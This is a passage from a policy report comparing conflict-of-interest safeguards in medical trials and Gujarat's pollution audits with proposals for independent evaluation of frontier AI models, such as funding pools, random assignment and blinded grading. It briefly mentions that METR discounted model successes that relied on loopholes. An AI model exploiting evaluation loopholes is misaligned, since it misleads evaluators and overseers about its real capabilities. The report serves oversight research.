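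*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register for AI would be cheaper to run than Open Payments in one respect, because only a few companies would file most of the reports. But it would have to cover people who are not physicians, and benefits other than money, such as free tokens, early access to a model and shares in private companies. It would also conflict with contracts like OpenAI's that make the terms of an assessment confidential, so a law would have to override them.

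### Registering evaluations in advance

When investigators register a trial, they state in a public database what they will test and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. This makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome later, and outsiders can see when a registered trial never reports its results. Registration therefore protects the design, the interpretation and the decision to publish.

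The most striking evidence for trial registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015). *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The investigators had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

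The other outcomes suggest why fewer of the later trials looked successful. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure that was not the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, almost half of the later trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. Of the earlier papers, 23% did not specify a main outcome.

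Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Investigators used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons are unlikely to be the cause. Industry had not withdrawn either, since companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials. But fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market by then, and perhaps fewer of the tested treatments worked. Because registration began for every trial at about the same time, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

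Comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in other fields are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, possibly because investigators registered early when they expected good results. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects in preregistered studies, though those studies had larger samples. Registration probably works best when it is compulsory and someone compares the published results with the plan.

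A company can run an AI benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test as if it had not yet begun. Nobody can do this with a medical trial that takes five years and needs thousands of patients. An AI register would therefore work better for outside evaluators, who could file their plans before the company gave them access. The register could keep each plan sealed until the evaluation ended, because publishing it immediately might help the company prepare for the test.

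Evaluators would also need to be able to change their plans. METR lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers disqualified successes that relied on loopholes, and nobody could have listed every loophole beforehand. Kalkar and colleagues would require a plan before each evaluation but allow changes that are documented and justified. A public list of evaluations that have started would be useful even if it didn't include detailed plans. Readers learned that Anthropic had dropped the check on its computing power only because METR was able to tell them, and OpenAI's contracts might prevent an assessor from disclosing a similar change.

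### Independent analysis of the data

Having another person reanalyse the data protects the interpretation and part of the grading. In July 2005 the medical journal JAMA began requiring a statistician at an academic institution to analyse the data from any industry-sponsored trial it published. The rule followed several well-known cases in which drug companies had hidden or manipulated unfavourable results.

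*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in JAMA and two rival journals in the three years before the rule and the three years after. It counted a trial as an industry trial even if a company had only supplied materials.

| Industry trials published | Three years before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 | 63 | -41% |
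| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 | 196 | +26% |
| The Lancet | 106 | 129 | +22% |
| All three | 368 | 388 | +5% |

The simplest explanation is that companies sent their papers to journals without the rule. Wager and colleagues consider this the most plausible explanation but could not check it because they had no breakdown of submissions by funding source. It does not fit well with the fall in JAMA's trials with joint industry and non-commercial funding, from 23 to 5, because academic statisticians usually analyse such trials anyway and the rule should hardly have affected them.

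JAMA dropped the requirement in June 2013. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, cited better reporting standards and greater access to data, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013). He also said that some people saw the rule as a barrier to publishing important trials, and that the academic analyses had not typically led to "meaningful changes" in the results during his two years as editor. No other major medical journal had adopted the rule.

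The rule may still have been useful despite Bauchner's observation. Companies may have analysed their data more carefully because they knew someone would check. The review *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites the argument that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". Companies with weaker analyses may also have submitted to other journals. But Rothman and Evans objected in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006) that independent academics have their own biases and usually escape the intense scrutiny that regulators give to companies. Rothman declared that he worked for a research organisation with drug company clients.

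A second team could reanalyse an AI evaluation quickly, because the evidence is mostly text and scores that a computer has already recorded. It could also repeat the test if the company kept the same version of the model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a second team would need Anthropic's permission to have the same access as METR.

JAMA's experience also suggests that one evaluator cannot impose the rule alone. If METR insisted on a second analysis and its competitors did not, an AI company could invite one of them instead. A regulator could apply the rule to every evaluator, and it would be easier to enforce because there are few AI companies.

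### Blinded grading

Blinding is the easiest safeguard to carry over from medicine to AI evaluation. An evaluator can remove the names from several models' answers and shuffle the answers before giving them to experts, so the experts do not know which company's model wrote each one.

Blinding protects only the grading. In the Penda study, it prevented the physicians who rated the records from favouring OpenAI's tool, but OpenAI still influenced the research question and the choice of outcome.

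Experts may recognise a model from its style. Evaluators can check for this by asking the experts to guess which company's model wrote each answer. If the answers come from three companies in equal numbers, random guesses will be right about a third of the time, so a much higher rate would mean the blinding had failed. Blinding is less practical in red teaming, where an expert talks to the model for hours and usually knows who is paying. The expert can still pass the conversation to someone else to rate.

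### Equity bans, recusal and cooling-off periods

Banning share ownership, or recusing anyone who owns shares, removes that tie from all five points at once. The evidence that such ties matter is reasonably good. FDA advisers who owned shares in a drug's sponsor were more likely to vote for the drug, though it is unclear whether the shares were the cause. The evidence on the drawbacks of bans is weaker, but the expertise of the FDA's committees fell when Congress capped conflict-of-interest waivers.

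*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to limit that drawback by proposing to ban only lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they declared them. The paper does not settle how to treat indirect holdings, such as an index fund that owns part of an AI company. It also acknowledges that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

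Illinois takes a simpler approach. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not tie the auditor's payment to the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The rule would not cover a competitor's investment in the auditor, which is the problem Bak-Coleman raised about Goodfire.

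The case for exceptions is much weaker for domain experts than for former AI company engineers. Few virologists or radiologists own shares in an AI company, so an evaluator could exclude those who do and still find someone qualified.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest from past jobs and the hope of future ones. The studies of drug trials and FDA votes did not test whether such periods change anyone's judgment, so the argument for them rests only on the incentives those jobs create. California considered a 12-month period in AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. LegiList's *AB 1405* describes a version that barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a version that also barred auditors from having any financial interest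 in the company apart from their fee.

A one-year rule on later employment may be too short to remove the temptation. The payments that Piller traced to the FDA adviser Jonathan Halperin came roughly three to six years after his vote, so such a rule would have allowed all of them. It would also not have covered consulting or research money unless it defined employment broadly.

A longer cooling-off period loses more relevant expertise in AI than in medicine, because someone who left an AI company three years ago may know little about its current methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. This resembles the rule that lets conflicted guideline panellists discuss a recommendation but not vote, and under either rule a respected specialist may still persuade everyone else. A virologist would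 lose little relevant expertise during a longer period, because knowledge of viruses does not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Since 2005, Italy has tried to change who decides what to study, which none of the safeguards so far does. It makes drug companies pay into a fund for independent trials. According to *Independent clinical research* by the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which runs the programme, the fund supports comparisons between medicines, research on rare diseases and safety studies, even where companies have little interest in the answer.

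Companies now pay 7% of what they spend on promotion each year, not counting staff, up from 5% originally, according to AIFA (2025). Part of the money goes to research. The first three funding calls approved 151 studies for about €78 million, according to *Feasibility and challenges of independent research on drugs* (2010).

*Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 of these projects, all on rare diseases. By November 2015, 39 (63%) had led to a published paper. This rate compares well with that in a study of 894 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, where 59% of the trials involving patients reached full publication over a longer period. Traversa and colleagues suggest that the Italian contracts helped by committing the researchers to publish their findings.

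One of the trials compared two products for severe haemophilia A, the inherited lack of a clotting protein. Patients who received the laboratory-made protein were more likely to develop antibodies against it than those who received protein from donated blood (hazard ratio 1.87, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.97). The product made from blood is also far cheaper. A company that sold the laboratory-made product would have had little reason to pay for this comparison.

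Traversa and colleagues show that independent researchers with pooled money can finish trials and answer questions that companies neglect. They did not compare the Italian results with company-funded trials of the same drugs, so they cannot say whether the levy reduced bias. The fund still depends on political support. The programme was on hold in 2016, partly because of scepticism about independent research. It later resumed, and the 2025 call offered €17.8 million, according to De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*.

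The main obstacle to copying the Italian approach is its slowness. The median time from contract to publication was 74 months, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. Part of the delay came from recruiting patients with rare diseases, which isn't necessary for AI tests. Even so, a fund that invited and reviewed applications for each new model would probably finish after the model's release. It would suit questions that can be studied over a longer period, such as whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work.

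### Assigning the evaluator: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from outside medicine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Until recently, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company chooses its own testers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

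- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

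Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and many of these fell just below it. Underreporting of violations was worst for airborne particles. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of factories broke the limit for particles, but standard audits cited only 7%. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most factories, taking all the readings would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably never took them.

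The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, which would reduce the rate of such reports from 29% to about 6%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them. This suggests that incentives can change what the same person reports, and that companies don't get favourable results only by choosing people who already favour them. The studies of drug trials could not separate these two explanations.

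The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Gujarat's old audit system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. False reporting was still widespread while factories chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings, so accreditation and rotation may not be enough for AI evaluation either.

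In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the economists' research network.

The same rules would probably achieve less in AI, for three reasons. First, Gujarat could shut down a factory that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, whereas most AI companies can refuse an evaluator. Second, random assignment does little if only two teams are qualified and both hope for work from the company. Third, a second visitor can measure a factory's pollution, but two biologists may honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's help deserves a 2 or a 3. Repeat checks would therefore work better for benchmark scores than for expert ratings. They might be easier than in Gujarat,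 because a company can preserve an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's past emissions can't be measured again.

### Four proposals for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes the smallest change to who pays. Besides its rules on equity and cooling-off periods, it proposes standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms. A new body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of US companies. AI companies could still choose and pay their auditors, as factories did in Gujarat. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Its many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing.

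*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.

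But contributions would be voluntary, and the plan has the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked a report could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta for further funding.

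A government body could assign the evaluators instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and match auditors to audits. The fees would again be optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out. But the memo itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. The clearinghouse could be affected too, and an auditor might then worry about pleasing the government instead of the company.

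In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a law that would require AI companies to pay fees into a pooled fund. A separately governed administrator would hold the money, and a committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would oversee the selection of an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the committee would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

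The fund would also set aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the repeats. These would be the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The fees have a precedent in medicine. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their products, but they do not choose the reviewers.

Kalkar and colleagues concede that many of the bodies their system needs do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Bids, committee decisions and objections would also take time, and METR had only ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The administrator could save time by approving a list of evaluators in advance and letting software pick from it, as Gujarat does. Two of the four authors belong to Humane Intelligence, which could bid for the work.

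Of the four plans, this one best fits the evidence because it stops companies from choosing their evaluators or declining to pay, but it is also the hardest to introduce. Until a legislature acts, evaluators can adopt blinded grading, equity bans and sealed plans on their own, though they still need the companies' agreement to publish what they find.

### How each safeguard transfers

The conclusions below apply to domain experts who test AI systems. The rules on equity and cooling-off periods would need more exceptions for people who have worked at AI companies.

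| Safeguard | Evidence | Main obstacle in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public payments register | Open Payments exposes undeclared ties, but nobody has shown that it improves judgment | No reporting law; free tokens and early access are hard to value | Carries over with changes |
| Registration | Successful heart trials fell from 57% to 8%; registered cancer and psychology studies were no less positive | Companies can run a test privately before registering it | Carries over with changes |
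| Independent analysis | Rarely changed results at JAMA, where industry trials fell by 41% | Confidential data; companies can choose evaluators without the rule | Carries over with changes, if it applies to every evaluator |
| Blinded grading | Stopped raters from favouring OpenAI's tool at Penda, but did not protect the question or design | Experts may recognise a model's style | Carries over |
| Equity bans and recusal | FDA advisers with a stake in the sponsor voted for it more often; a cap on waivers may have reduced expertise | Few qualified people for some tasks | Carries over |
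| Cooling-off periods | No direct test; some FDA advisers received large payments years after voting | Inside knowledge of models dates quickly | Carries over with changes |
| Levy with open calls for research | 63% of Italy's rare disease projects led to a paper, after a median of 74 months | Models change within months | Does not carry over to tests before release |
| Central payment, random assignment and repeat checks | False reports of compliance fell by 80% in Gujarat, outside medicine | Companies can refuse access; few evaluators to choose from | Carries over with changes, if the law compels companies to take part |
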